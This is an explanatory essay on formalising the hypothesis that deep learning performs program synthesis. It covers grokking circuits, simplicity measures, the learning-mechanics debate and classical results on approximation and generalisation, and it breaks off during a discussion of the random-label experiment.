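# Turning a hypothesis about how deep learning works into theorems: the reasons, the barriers and the proposed ways past them

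## The hypothesis and the ideas needed to state it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses examples to train neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers. Today's image classifiers and language models are built this way, but researchers still don't agree on why it works so well. One informal answer with many adherents is the program synthesis hypothesis, the idea that training a network amounts to searching for a simple program that explains the data. Formalising this hypothesis would mean restating it with defined objects and stated assumptions, so that somebody could prove it, refute it or test it by measurement.

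The researcher Zach Furman stated the claim in full in January 2026. He proposed that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple, compositional algorithms (ones built from simple, reusable parts) that explain the data. He does not claim the idea is new. He says it is common at the large AI laboratories and among people who reverse-engineer trained networks, and that many of them probably reached it independently, though he would not call it an accepted opinion in machine learning at large. One earlier trace of the idea is the mathematician Dan Murfet's note *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (2018). Furman credits Murfet and his students with some of the mathematical ideas he hopes to use.

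Furman calls the claim a hypothesis. He is most confident in it for supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct answer, and for self-supervised learning, where the answers come from the data itself, as when a language model predicts the next word. He thinks it also applies to reinforcement learning and to the diffusion models that generate images, but he has thought less about those.

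Furman uses "program" to mean a solution that composes simple pieces, each of which handles only a few inputs, as a logic gate handles two or three bits. This is narrower than the trivial sense in which every network is a program because a computer can run it. He compares a network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The architecture is the grid and the weights are the configuration. The hypothesis is about the circuit, or effective program, which is the computation that a trained network actually carries out. Programming-language researchers use "synthesis" for practical techniques that generate code from specifications or examples. Furman borrows the word because he expects training to construct a program piece by piece, unlike the classical theory of ideal learning, which enumerates all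 programs.

### Weights, loss and the map between them

A network takes an input $x$, say the pixels of a photograph, multiplies and adds using its stored numbers, the weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches an output. Write $w$ for the list of all the weights and $f_w$ for the input-output function that the network computes with them. Training needs a score for how badly $f_w$ does on the $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. A common choice of this score, the loss, is the mean squared error

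$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f_w(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss $L$ in small steps. Each step computes the slope of $L$ at the current weights and moves them slightly downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. Both methods use only local information about the loss.

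The parameter-function map, $w \mapsto f_w$, sends each setting of the weights to its function. The loss $L(w) = \ell(f_w)$ applies this map and then measures how far the resulting function lies from the data, using $\ell(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - g(x_i))^2$ for any function $g$. This distance $\ell$ is convex (bowl-shaped) and is the same whether one fits a polynomial or a transformer. Furman infers that whatever is special about networks must lie mostly in the map. He admits that the argument is not airtight, since it treats the details of the optimiser as secondary.

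A toy network with two weights shows how much difference the map from weights to functions can make. Let $f_w(x) = w_1 w_2 x$ and let the target be $6x$. Only one function of this form fits best, and the loss falls steadily along a straight line from any other function to it. But infinitely many pairs of weights compute that function, including $(2,3)$, $(1,6)$ and $(-2,-3)$. The midpoint of $(2,3)$ and $(-2,-3)$ is $(0,0)$, where the output is always zero and fits the target badly. The gradient of the loss is also zero there, so gradient descent started at that point never moves.

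Training data rarely determine a single function. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution to another when both fit the data, and a simplicity bias is a bias towards solutions with short descriptions. The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, $K(s)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object $s$ on a fixed universal computer. A million-digit string that repeats 01 has a complexity of at most a few hundred bits, because the program "Print 01 five hundred thousand times" produces it. A million digits drawn at random need about 3.3 million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one such string in a million has a program 25 bits shorter than that. The first million digits of π look just as random but have a short program. Switching to another universal computer changes $K$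 by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two machines, which matters little for long strings and more for short ones.

### A network that learned to add

Proponents most often cite a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained to add modulo 113. It takes two numbers between 0 and 112 and must output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Training uses about 30 per cent of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs, and the rest serve as the test. The number of functions that agree with the training pairs has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of those functions is addition modulo 113.

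Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) were the first to report what happens in such experiments, in *Grokking*, and they named it grokking. In their most dramatic run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted the training examples almost perfectly within a thousand steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy on unseen examples only near a million. The modulus-113 experiment, which retellings (including Furman's) often credit to them too, comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then analysed how it worked internally.

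What they found inside was trigonometry. The network places each number $a$ on several circles at once, by storing $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for a handful of frequencies; in the main run $k$ was 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. (These $w_k$ are angles, not weights.) Its middle layers multiply such terms together and so add the angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

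where $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, with a matching identity for the sine. The last layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score made up of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, summed over the frequencies, and the highest score wins.

Take $100 + 50$, which is 37 modulo 113. For $c = 37$ every cosine equals 1, so the score is 5 if the five frequencies count equally. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At $k = 14$, for example, the wrong answer 45 gets a cosine of 0.998. But 45 does worse at the other four frequencies, and its total is about 1.4. The right answer scores highest because it is the only one at which all the cosines peak together.

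This reading of the weights has unusually good support. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. The loss fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five, so the rest of the output had been slightly harming performance.

The network learned the trigonometric circuit more gradually than the test curve suggests. In the first 1,400 epochs it memorised the training pairs. From then until about epoch 9,400, accuracy hardly changed on either set of pairs, yet deleting the key frequencies hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, because the circuit was already taking over from memorisation. Test accuracy jumped only in the next stage, as the memorised part faded. The paper attributes this to weight decay, which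 pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so favours the circuit that does the job with smaller weights. Its networks never generalised on this task without weight decay or some other regulariser. However, Power and colleagues' network generalised in a million-step run without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be a general requirement.

The circuit is the evidence that bears on the hypothesis, because the delay itself is weak evidence for anything program-like. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights, and they could induce it on images and language and remove it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression.

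The circuit is not always the same. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. They found that a version with fixed, uniform attention (attention being the component that combines information from the two inputs) used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. They call the original the Clock. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and its scores carry an extra factor $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$. That factor vanishes when the two inputs sit on opposite sides of the circle, so a single circle can't identify the answer for those pairs. The network got 32.8 per cent of answers right with only one circle left in place and 91.4 per cent with three. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.

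McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out the same plan. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, the network intersects these sets, and a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus is enough. The training procedure also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared several learning rules at modulus 31 and found Clock-like scores under all of them, but a network trained under one rule spread its reliance over more frequencies than one trained under the standard rule.

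It is harder to explain why training produces circles and frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial proof for two-layer networks. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others, so the random starting weights determine which frequencies dominate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that most earlier work started from the trained network and worked back to its circuit. Showing in this way that a Fourier solution exists does not prove that gradient descent must find it.

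### Function fitter or program finder

The usual alternative treats a network as a generic function fitter. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. On this view, the weights solve an optimisation problem and there is no reason to expect them to mean anything. The view is not false, but it does not explain why the addition network learned a trigonometric algorithm rather than a memorised table. Both fit the training pairs equally well, but only the algorithm extends to the remaining pairs. The network learned the algorithm largely because of weight decay, and it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to large networks trained on natural data.

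Furman defends the hypothesis against the objection that it is trivial because programs are functions too, which would make "searching for programs" a grander name for curve fitting. Polynomial regression fits curves, but nobody credits it with finding algorithms, because the practitioner has fixed a narrow family of functions beforehand. Networks can express more or less any efficient computation, so it is surprising that training in so large a space does not simply end in memorisation. This argument does not establish that the hypothesis is true. The addition network shows that training can find an algorithm, but in a tiny model on a mathematically tidy task. Furman concedes that such clean results are rare and, taken alone, would be consistent with an edge case.

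### Why nobody could prove it yet

The most obvious theorem, that gradient descent quickly finds a short program whenever one fits the data, is false if standard cryptography is secure, because pseudorandom functions have short programs but no fast learner can learn them from examples. A true version would have to specify which targets, architectures and training procedures it covers, and define "simple" and "program" for a network given only as a list of weights.

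Kolmogorov complexity does not settle that last point, because it depends only on the function a network computes. Two networks could both add correctly on all 12,769 pairs, one by trigonometry and the other by looking up answers in a complete stored table. $K$ would have the same small value for both, and they may also have the same number of weights. Yet anyone who believes the hypothesis would want to say that only the first has found the simple program. Replacing simple programs with simple functions in the hypothesis would not be enough, because gradient descent also depends on how the function is implemented. In the toy network, $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ compute the same function, but if the target changes, a small gradient descent step changes that function almost three times as fast from $(1,6)$ as from $(2,3)$. The theory therefore needs a third object, the effective program, somewhere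 between the weights and the function.

Defining and measuring that object is the first of three barriers. Programs are discrete but weights vary smoothly, so a network that runs one algorithm can gradually change into one that runs another, with no obvious boundary between them. Many settings of the weights are also degenerate, meaning that changing them in some direction leaves the function the same to first order. For example, if a neuron never fires, its outgoing weights can take any value, so counting weights overstates the size of the program.

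The second barrier is that no computer can compute the universal prior, the natural model for a learner that prefers short programs. This prior, introduced by Ray Solomonoff, assigns a weight to every program and halves it for each extra bit of length. Even its computable approximations take exponential time or worse. If deep learning does something similar in a practical amount of time, a theory of it must explain how.

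The third is the search. The loss of a real network is non-convex, like that of the two-weight toy, but it has millions or billions of dimensions, with saddles and possibly separate valleys, and SGD uses only the local slope. Even if some setting of the weights implements the simple program, nothing said so far guarantees a downhill path to it.

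## What a precise statement would add, and the case against seeking one

Networks work well without any of these definitions, so it is fair to ask what supplying them would add. Furman's case for them starts from a complaint he made in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), the essay in which he set out the hypothesis: explanations of deep learning tend to fit one finding each. Researchers have an account of double descent, in which test error gets worse and then better again as a network grows, and other accounts of how induction heads form (parts of a language model that notice a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as before). These accounts have no common foundation. Furman worries that the field is collecting epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to make their model fit. He adds that people call an ability "emergent" when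 nobody can explain it, which names the puzzle without solving it.

### What precision would buy

The most obvious benefit of a precise statement is that evidence could refute it. It is hard to say what would count against the program synthesis hypothesis as it stands. Furman admits that most networks look like a mess inside, and he answers with a thought experiment adapted from the paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Neuroscientists who probed and disabled single transistors in an old chip would not discover how its Atari games work. The chip runs a program, but its logic isn't visible at the level of transistors. This is a good point, but it means that a tidy circuit counts as evidence for the hypothesis while a messy one doesn't count against it. To fix this, someone would need a way to measure how simple a network's program is without having a readable circuit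 or knowing how well the network does on new data.

The two-weight network from the previous section shows how quickly a precise claim can fail. Suppose someone claims that gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data. With $f_w(x) = w_1 w_2 x$ and the target $6x$, the smallest weights, measured by $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, are $w_1 = w_2 = \sqrt{6}$ (or both negative), which gives a total of 12. But when the steps are very small, gradient descent changes $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. A run that starts at $(3, 1)$ keeps that difference at 8 and ends near $(3.35, 1.79)$, where the total is about 14.4, so the claim is false. With a little weight decay, the difference shrinks towards zero, the run ends close to $w_1 = w_2 = \sqrt{6}$, and the claim is nearly true. The loose version, "training prefers small weights", does not distinguish between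 these two cases.

A refutation of this kind applies only to the version of the hypothesis that somebody wrote down. For example, cryptography already rules out the claim that gradient descent quickly finds any short program that fits. Furman raises this example himself in the discussion under his essay and still keeps the hypothesis, as he is entitled to. But a refutable statement helps only if proponents say beforehand which version they would have to see refuted to give up the hypothesis.

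Precision also makes circular reasoning easier to spot, although it doesn't prevent it. One common proof that Solomonoff's ideal learner is optimal assumes that the data can be generated by a short program, which, as Furman notes, builds in the conclusion. Because the proof is formal and lists its assumptions, a reader can find the circular one more easily than in an essay.

The hypothesis has a similar trap, because "simple" could come to mean little more than "whatever the learner favours". Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of learning in models with degenerate points, gives each solution a number called the learning coefficient, and an idealised Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low coefficient. Furman warns against calling those solutions simple, and concluding that networks have a simplicity bias, without separately showing that a low coefficient goes with a short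 program. He also points out that a simplicity bias explains good performance only if real tasks tend to have simple solutions, which is a fact about the world and not about networks. The same measure of simplicity would have to be used for the networks' bias and for the tasks' solutions.

Rival explanations can coexist for years when nobody states them exactly. Furman mentions two for why networks generalise, one based on SGD's tendency to find flat regions of the loss and the other on a simplified model of very wide networks. When people get more specific, others can raise specific objections, as in an argument on the forum LessWrong under the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026). One reader suggested that singular learning theory had already explained generalisation, because simpler solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights. Others replied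 that the theory covers Bayesian learners, not SGD, and that showing which solutions a network tends to learn does not show that those solutions are good.

A critic and a defender of the theory then discussed a question they could check. The theory relies on an approximation that keeps only the terms that matter most as the number of examples grows, and the question was whether those terms already matter most at the number of examples where real networks begin to generalise. The critic guessed that in most reasonable cases they don't, was most confident about networks with far more weights than examples, and invited the defender to record the opposite guess. This is a much better question than whether the theory "explains" generalisation, though nobody in the thread settled it.

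Sometimes several rival claims share one name. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with 14 authors, lists as an open problem whether deep learning minimises some notion of complexity and, if so, which one. Its candidates include Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size and the size of the weights. These measures can disagree about whether two solutions are equally complex. Kolmogorov complexity can't separate the toy network's $(2,3)$ from its $(1,6)$, but their squared weights add up to 13 and 37.

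The hope of unifying separate findings is harder to assess. Furman thinks one idea could explain how networks of practical size can represent functions of a million pixels, why they generalise, and why different networks arrive at similar internal representations. A loose enough explanation can easily cover all three, but the unification would be real if one measured quantity appeared in each explanation. Defining the findings precisely may also change them. Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which the apparent convergence of representations depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

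A theorem also has conditions, so its users know when they can rely on it. Simon and colleagues apply this to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks. Its practitioners usually assume that a feature (something the network keeps track of, such as the presence of a wheel) corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They also tend to assume that features and circuits are located in particular components, that each matters for only a few inputs, and that large computations consist of simpler ones. A theory could specify when each assumption holds. The last assumption is close to what Furman means by a program, so a formal version of his hypothesis would bear on it directly. Such conditions help only if someone can check them on a real network.

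The largest promised benefits concern safety, where the support is weakest. Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably have to regulate AI and will struggle to do so if nobody can describe it. Imbue, an AI company that funds the work and has Simon as a research fellow, published an interview alongside the paper. In it, Simon said that theory could give the public a way to talk about these systems in terms other than how much text and computation went into them. His co-author Daniel Kunin added that tracing the influence of particular training data would help in copyright disputes. These hopes are reasonable, but a safety auditor mostly wants to know what one particular network is doing, and averages over many networks won't settle that. A formal account of the effective program might, but nobody has yet managed to define that program.

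### Reading the mathematics off the difficulty

Furman's other reason for trying is that a well-described difficulty suggests the mathematics that would resolve it. Since one program can change smoothly into another, a workable definition must let the program's size vary with position in weight space. Degenerate points allow this, because a network with neurons that never fire behaves like a smaller network. Algebraic geometry studies such points and connects discrete algebraic structure with continuous shapes, which leads Furman to singular learning theory.

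He applies the same reasoning to the search. Gradient descent follows paths, so a theory should specify which programs are neighbours. If simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones, training could build a solution piece by piece instead of trying every program in turn.

This seems a sensible way to choose what to study, and Furman doesn't claim much more for it. He calls the part about paths speculative and imprecise. But other people have described the same difficulty differently. In the Imbue interview, Kunin describes learning as movement, since training moves a model through the space of its weights, and observes that physicists have spent centuries developing tools for movement. Since he and Furman start from the same facts but turn to different fields, a good fit between a difficulty and a tool is weak evidence that the tool will work.

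### Learning mechanics

Kunin's remark is the idea behind the 2026 paper. Simon and colleagues believe that a theory of deep learning is already emerging and will look like a branch of physics. They call it learning mechanics. It would describe training mostly through coarse statistics of the whole network, much as a physicist describes a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each molecule.

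They give scientific, practical and safety reasons for wanting it. The scientific reason is that technology has often come before the theory that explains it, and the theory has then explained much more. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had thermodynamics, which turned out to apply to far more than engines. A theory of artificial networks might likewise help explain brains. The practical reason is that engineers still choose many training settings by trial and error, which is expensive at scale. The safety reasons are the ones above, along with support for interpretability.

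The paper sets out seven desiderata for learning mechanics. The theory should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from the rules of training and treats any assumption about what trained networks look like as a temporary aid that it must eventually explain. It should be mathematical and predictive, with unambiguous claims about quantities that simple experiments can check. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together, though not in every detail. It should be intuitive, in the sense of preferring a simple insight to a technically impressive result. It should be useful to engineers and to people working on safety, and it should be humble, with stated limits. It is expected to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, a limitation accepted in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere.

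By these standards, the program synthesis hypothesis is not yet a theory. It is ambitious and fairly intuitive, but it is not mathematical and makes no numerical predictions that experiments could test.

The work that Simon and colleagues praise also favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. A worst-case bound is a guarantee, for instance that the error on new examples will stay below some limit for every possible source of data in a stated class. Because the limit must hold for the hardest source, it may be far above the error seen in practice. An average-case prediction describes what will typically happen, with no guarantee about the exceptions.

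Simon's example in the interview is the sharpness of the loss, which measures how steeply it curves in its steepest direction. For a simple valley $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$ with sharpness $s$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turns $w$ into $(1-\eta s)w$. If $s$ is below $2/\eta$, the steps lead to the bottom. If it is above $2/\eta$, they overshoot by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. In real networks, Jeremy Cohen (one of the 14 authors) and his collaborators found that sharpness rises during training and then levels off at about $2/\eta$. The textbook calculation gives the threshold but does not explain why sharpness rises to it and stays there. Theorists have since worked on this and can now describe the effect of the learning rate as a penalty on curvature. The pattern appears this cleanly only when every step uses all the training data.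 Nobody has proved that it must appear in every network, but anyone can check for it.

### Proofs first or predictions first

To study Furman's hypothesis, someone who puts theorems first would define the effective program and its length, state conditions on the data and the architecture, and try to prove that training comes close to the shortest program that fits. Someone who puts predictions first would instead pick a measurable stand-in for simplicity, record it across many networks, look for a law that links it to performance on new data, and only then try to derive the law.

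The theorem-first programme risks producing correct proofs about the wrong thing. A proof's assumptions may not hold for any network that people train, or its definitions may fix an idea before anyone understands it. Simon illustrates the second risk with the history of gases. Chemists first measured how pressure, volume and temperature vary together, then combined the resulting laws into one, which made it possible to guess that gases consist of bouncing molecules. It would have been much harder to start from molecules and guess that pressure exists. He thinks string theorists are now in roughly that position.

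The worry about premature definitions has some force here. The obvious way to define what a network has learned is to divide the weights into regions, one for each program, but this fails because the boundaries would be arbitrary. People who reverse-engineer networks do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanism either. But Furman found out what was wrong with the obvious definition only by trying it, and early formal work does most harm when people treat its definitions as settled. Mathematics can also remain useful after its first interpretation turns out to be wrong. *thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic review by a researcher in the area, argues that progress depends on having the right basic objects, and gives the example of Lorentz and Poincaré, who had much of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein worked out what it meant. The argument is correct,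 but the example also shows that the equations were worth having beforehand.

The prediction-first programme has the opposite weakness. A law that holds on average may fail without warning in a case that matters, and without a proof there is no list of the conditions under which it holds. It is also easy to "predict" what everyone already knows. And a theory can predict coarse statistics well without identifying which algorithm a network runs, which is what the program synthesis hypothesis is about. Simon says in the interview that he does not expect a complete guarantee for deep learning for some time, and that understanding separate pockets is useful meanwhile. This is a fair position for someone who studies training as a physicist would, but Furman's claim needs more than that, because it concerns what training arrives at across a very wide range of tasks.

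Few people defend either programme in its pure form. In an older dispute about whether deep learning lacks rigour, Ali Rahimi wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "Math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experienced builders of networks knew. Simon and colleagues give newcomers much the same advice.

### Whether theory is possible, and whether anyone needs it

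One argument against seeking a theory of deep learning is that competent people have already looked for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that today's large networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences took decades too. These points don't show that a theory exists. Their stronger argument is that researchers can write down the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The obstacle is complexity, which theorists have already reduced in some cases.

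The best example is a recipe called maximal update parameterisation, or μP. Trying several learning rates on a full-size model costs too much, so engineers would like to choose one on a small model. Under the standard recipe, that rate is too high for the full-size model, because the best rate falls as the network gets wider. μP rescales the learning rate and the starting weights so that the best rate stays nearly the same. Greg Yang and his collaborators derived it by asking what happens as the width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation does not fully account for how well the recipe works at the widths people use.

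Practitioners mostly remain unconvinced, and Furman grants that they have good reason. For decades, general methods trained on data beat systems that experts had designed by hand, so the sensible course was to scale up what worked and stop asking why. In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a LessWrong reviewer called the 2026 paper more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment and found its applications weak for so confident a title. The reviewer argued that most work in the area explains known results after the fact, and that μP, the main exception, can also be reached by experiment or with a simple toy model. Engineers had told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind was no use to them for large language models, whereas Simon says in the interview that μP was widely used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both claims are hearsay, and they are hard to reconcile.

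The review's criticism that matters most for the program synthesis hypothesis is that learning mechanics is not ambitious enough. It offers no hope of working out which algorithms a particular network has learned. Even if it succeeded completely, it could therefore not be used to audit a network rigorously, and it would fall short of the paper's title.

Three days later the reviewer partly took it back. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* explains that the reviewer had thought μP was one brilliant person's achievement, then learned that Yang built on earlier work about how signals travel through very wide networks at the start of training. μP therefore belonged to a tradition in which results accumulate and practice has confirmed predictions that could have failed. The reviewer still doubts that anyone is close to explaining why SGD generalises or which features a network will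 learn. Furman's hypothesis is meant to answer those questions, so the retraction supports the general case for theory more than it supports Furman's case.

Some critics accept the need for theory but think it should be about data. One commenter on the review argued that the missing complexity is probably in the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have had so much trouble connecting with the best language models. The reviewer answered that a rock can't learn from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too. Simon and colleagues want both kinds of theory. The program synthesis hypothesis also requires both, since the hypothesis is that the data have a simple explanation and that training finds it. Theories of data are in a poor state, and *thoughts on learning mechanics* reports none that its author finds satisfying.

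Others object that a model's behavior is what matters, and that a theory of its weights is too low-level to help. Simon and colleagues compare their subject to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology, and they expect to need all three. The comparison is fair, but it also supports the objection, because physics alone is of very little use to a psychologist.

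A newer objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it, so theorists might as well wait. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight requires a theory humans can follow. The LessWrong reviewer considered this their weakest reply, largely because of doubts about how useful current theory is. The claim about breakthroughs is only a forecast, but the point about oversight is stronger because it holds whether people or AI find the theory.

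### The charge that the hypothesis is trivial

All of this assumes there is something to formalise. A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory read Furman's essay and could not see what it claimed. People who evolve programs by computer have a saying that learning programs is generalised curve-fitting, and the commenter used to have students search for a small program that fits a curve. If programs are just fancy curves, Furman's long essay restated what everybody in the field already knew.

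Furman granted that a search for programs is, almost by definition, a search for functions. But he replied that we need to explain why deep learning behaves like a simplicity-biased search through nearly all programs, even though nobody designed it to and nobody knows how to do such a search efficiently on purpose.

Part of the trouble was the name, which has had its own meaning in the commenter's field for about 60 years. Furman had contrasted synthesis with brute-force enumeration, which is the first synthesis technique that introductory courses teach. The commenter proposed "program induction" instead. Furman had considered it, but thought it suggested predicting sequences and fitted reinforcement learning badly. The claim doesn't depend on the name, but the commenter has the better case about it, since it led an expert reader to misunderstand the whole essay.

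The commenter then reread the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of the disputed term. The claim now made sense but seemed obvious, because the commenter couldn't see what else networks would be doing besides searching for simple solutions made of parts. Furman answered that many researchers do not accept the claim, and that some academics still describe language models as shallow pattern-matchers.

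By then Furman and the commenter seemed to agree, but they cannot tell whether they do until somebody says how strong the simplicity bias is, and in what units. The commenter expected networks to find a fairly simple solution, though not the simplest, while Furman speaks of a strong simplicity bias. Under Solomonoff's universal prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight. A learner that reduced the weight by only one per cent per bit would also rank every short program above every longer one, so it would have a simplicity bias in the loose sense. But the number of possible programs roughly doubles with each bit, so the long programs would together far outweigh the short ones, and the learner would nearly always end up with a long program.

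## How to tell whether a theorem explains trained networks

A theorem could state the strength of that bias exactly and still explain very little about the networks people train. Deep learning theory already has several theorems like this. Mathematicians have proved what networks can represent, how far test error can differ from training error, and when gradient descent must keep lowering the loss. The proofs are correct, but each needs an assumption that trained networks violate. Knowing how researchers noticed this is useful because a formal version of the program synthesis hypothesis could fail in the same ways.

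### Networks that can represent anything

The universal approximation theorem from the first section holds for networks of the form $g(x) = \sum_j c_j\,\varphi(a_j \cdot x + b_j)$, where $\varphi$ is any continuous function that is not a polynomial. It guarantees a close approximation given enough neurons, but it does not bound how many are needed.

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli showed in 1989 how large such numbers can get. They considered all functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $r$, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay within a fixed limit. Suppose a method describes each of these functions with $N$ numbers that vary continuously with the function. To guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$, it needs

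$$N \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-d/r}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $r = 1$ and $d = 10$, this is $0.1^{-10} = 10^{10}$, or ten billion numbers for a function of ten inputs (leaving out a constant factor). The ten-dimensional unit cube contains $10^{10}$ cells of width 0.1, and a function with a limited slope can bulge slightly up or down in each one, whatever it does in the others. A description of an arbitrary function of this kind has to record all those choices.

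Real networks use far fewer numbers. An image classifier in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, takes colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 inputs. It has about 1.65 million weights and labels 89 per cent of new images correctly. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $r$, the formula would require $10^{2352}$ numbers. The comparison is rough, because a classifier does not have to be accurate on every possible grid of pixels, most of which look like static. But the main false assumption is that the target could be any function of the given smoothness. The functions people want networks to learn must have some further structure.

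Depth-separation results suggest that that structure might be composition in steps. They identify functions that a deep network can represent with few neurons and a shallow one cannot, and these functions tend to be built up in steps. A simple example is Matus Telgarsky's sawtooth, which starts from a tent function on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two neurons of the common type that outputs $\max(z, 0)$ can compute the tent. Feeding the output into another copy of the tent doubles the number of teeth, so 20 layers, with 40 neurons in all, produce a sawtooth with $2^{20}$ straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so the same sawtooth would need more than a million neurons.

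Mhaskar and Poggio (2016) proved a result that greatly reduces the count in the ten-input example if the function combines its inputs two at a time, as in a knockout tournament. Such a function consists of nine two-input functions. A deep network wired in the same pattern has to approximate only those, and each requires about $\varepsilon^{-2/r} = 100$ numbers, so the total is about 900 instead of ten billion.

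This is encouraging for the program synthesis hypothesis, in which a program is a composition of small pieces. However, nobody has proved that recognising a cat is a composition of this kind. The tournament result also assumes that the network's wiring matches the structure of the target, and the sawtooth is a function designed to be hard for shallow networks to approximate. Above all, these theorems only concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them.

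It is also easy to prove that suitable weights exist when the network only has to fit a finite training set. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct examples with $d$ inputs each. They project the examples onto a line on which no two coincide, and place one neuron's threshold just before each example. The first example then activates only the first neuron, the second activates only the first two, and so on, so they can set the outgoing weights one at a time to get every label right. For 50,000 of the small images, this takes 102,352 weights. The classifier has 16 times as many, so it has ample capacity to memorise the labels.

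### Capacity and the random-label experiment

Statistical learning theory was supposed to explain when a learner generalises and when it memorises. Its usual method is uniform convergence, which bounds the difference between training error and test error for every network in a class at once. In the simplest version, the class $H$ is finite. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ examples, every network in $H$ satisfies

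$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The classifier's 1.65 million weights, at 32 bits each, allow $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ settings. With 50,000 examples, the right-hand side comes to about 19. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, this bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but gives no information.

Theorists have better ways to measure capacity than counting settings. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training inputs. Real networks might have low capacity by one of these measures, in which case the bound based on counting settings is merely loose.

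Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and trained several networks on it. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the accuracies, in per cent, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
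|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

All three networks memorised the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On new images they did no better than chance (10 per cent). A larger Inception network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on ImageNet, with more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. The networks could even fit images of random pixels.

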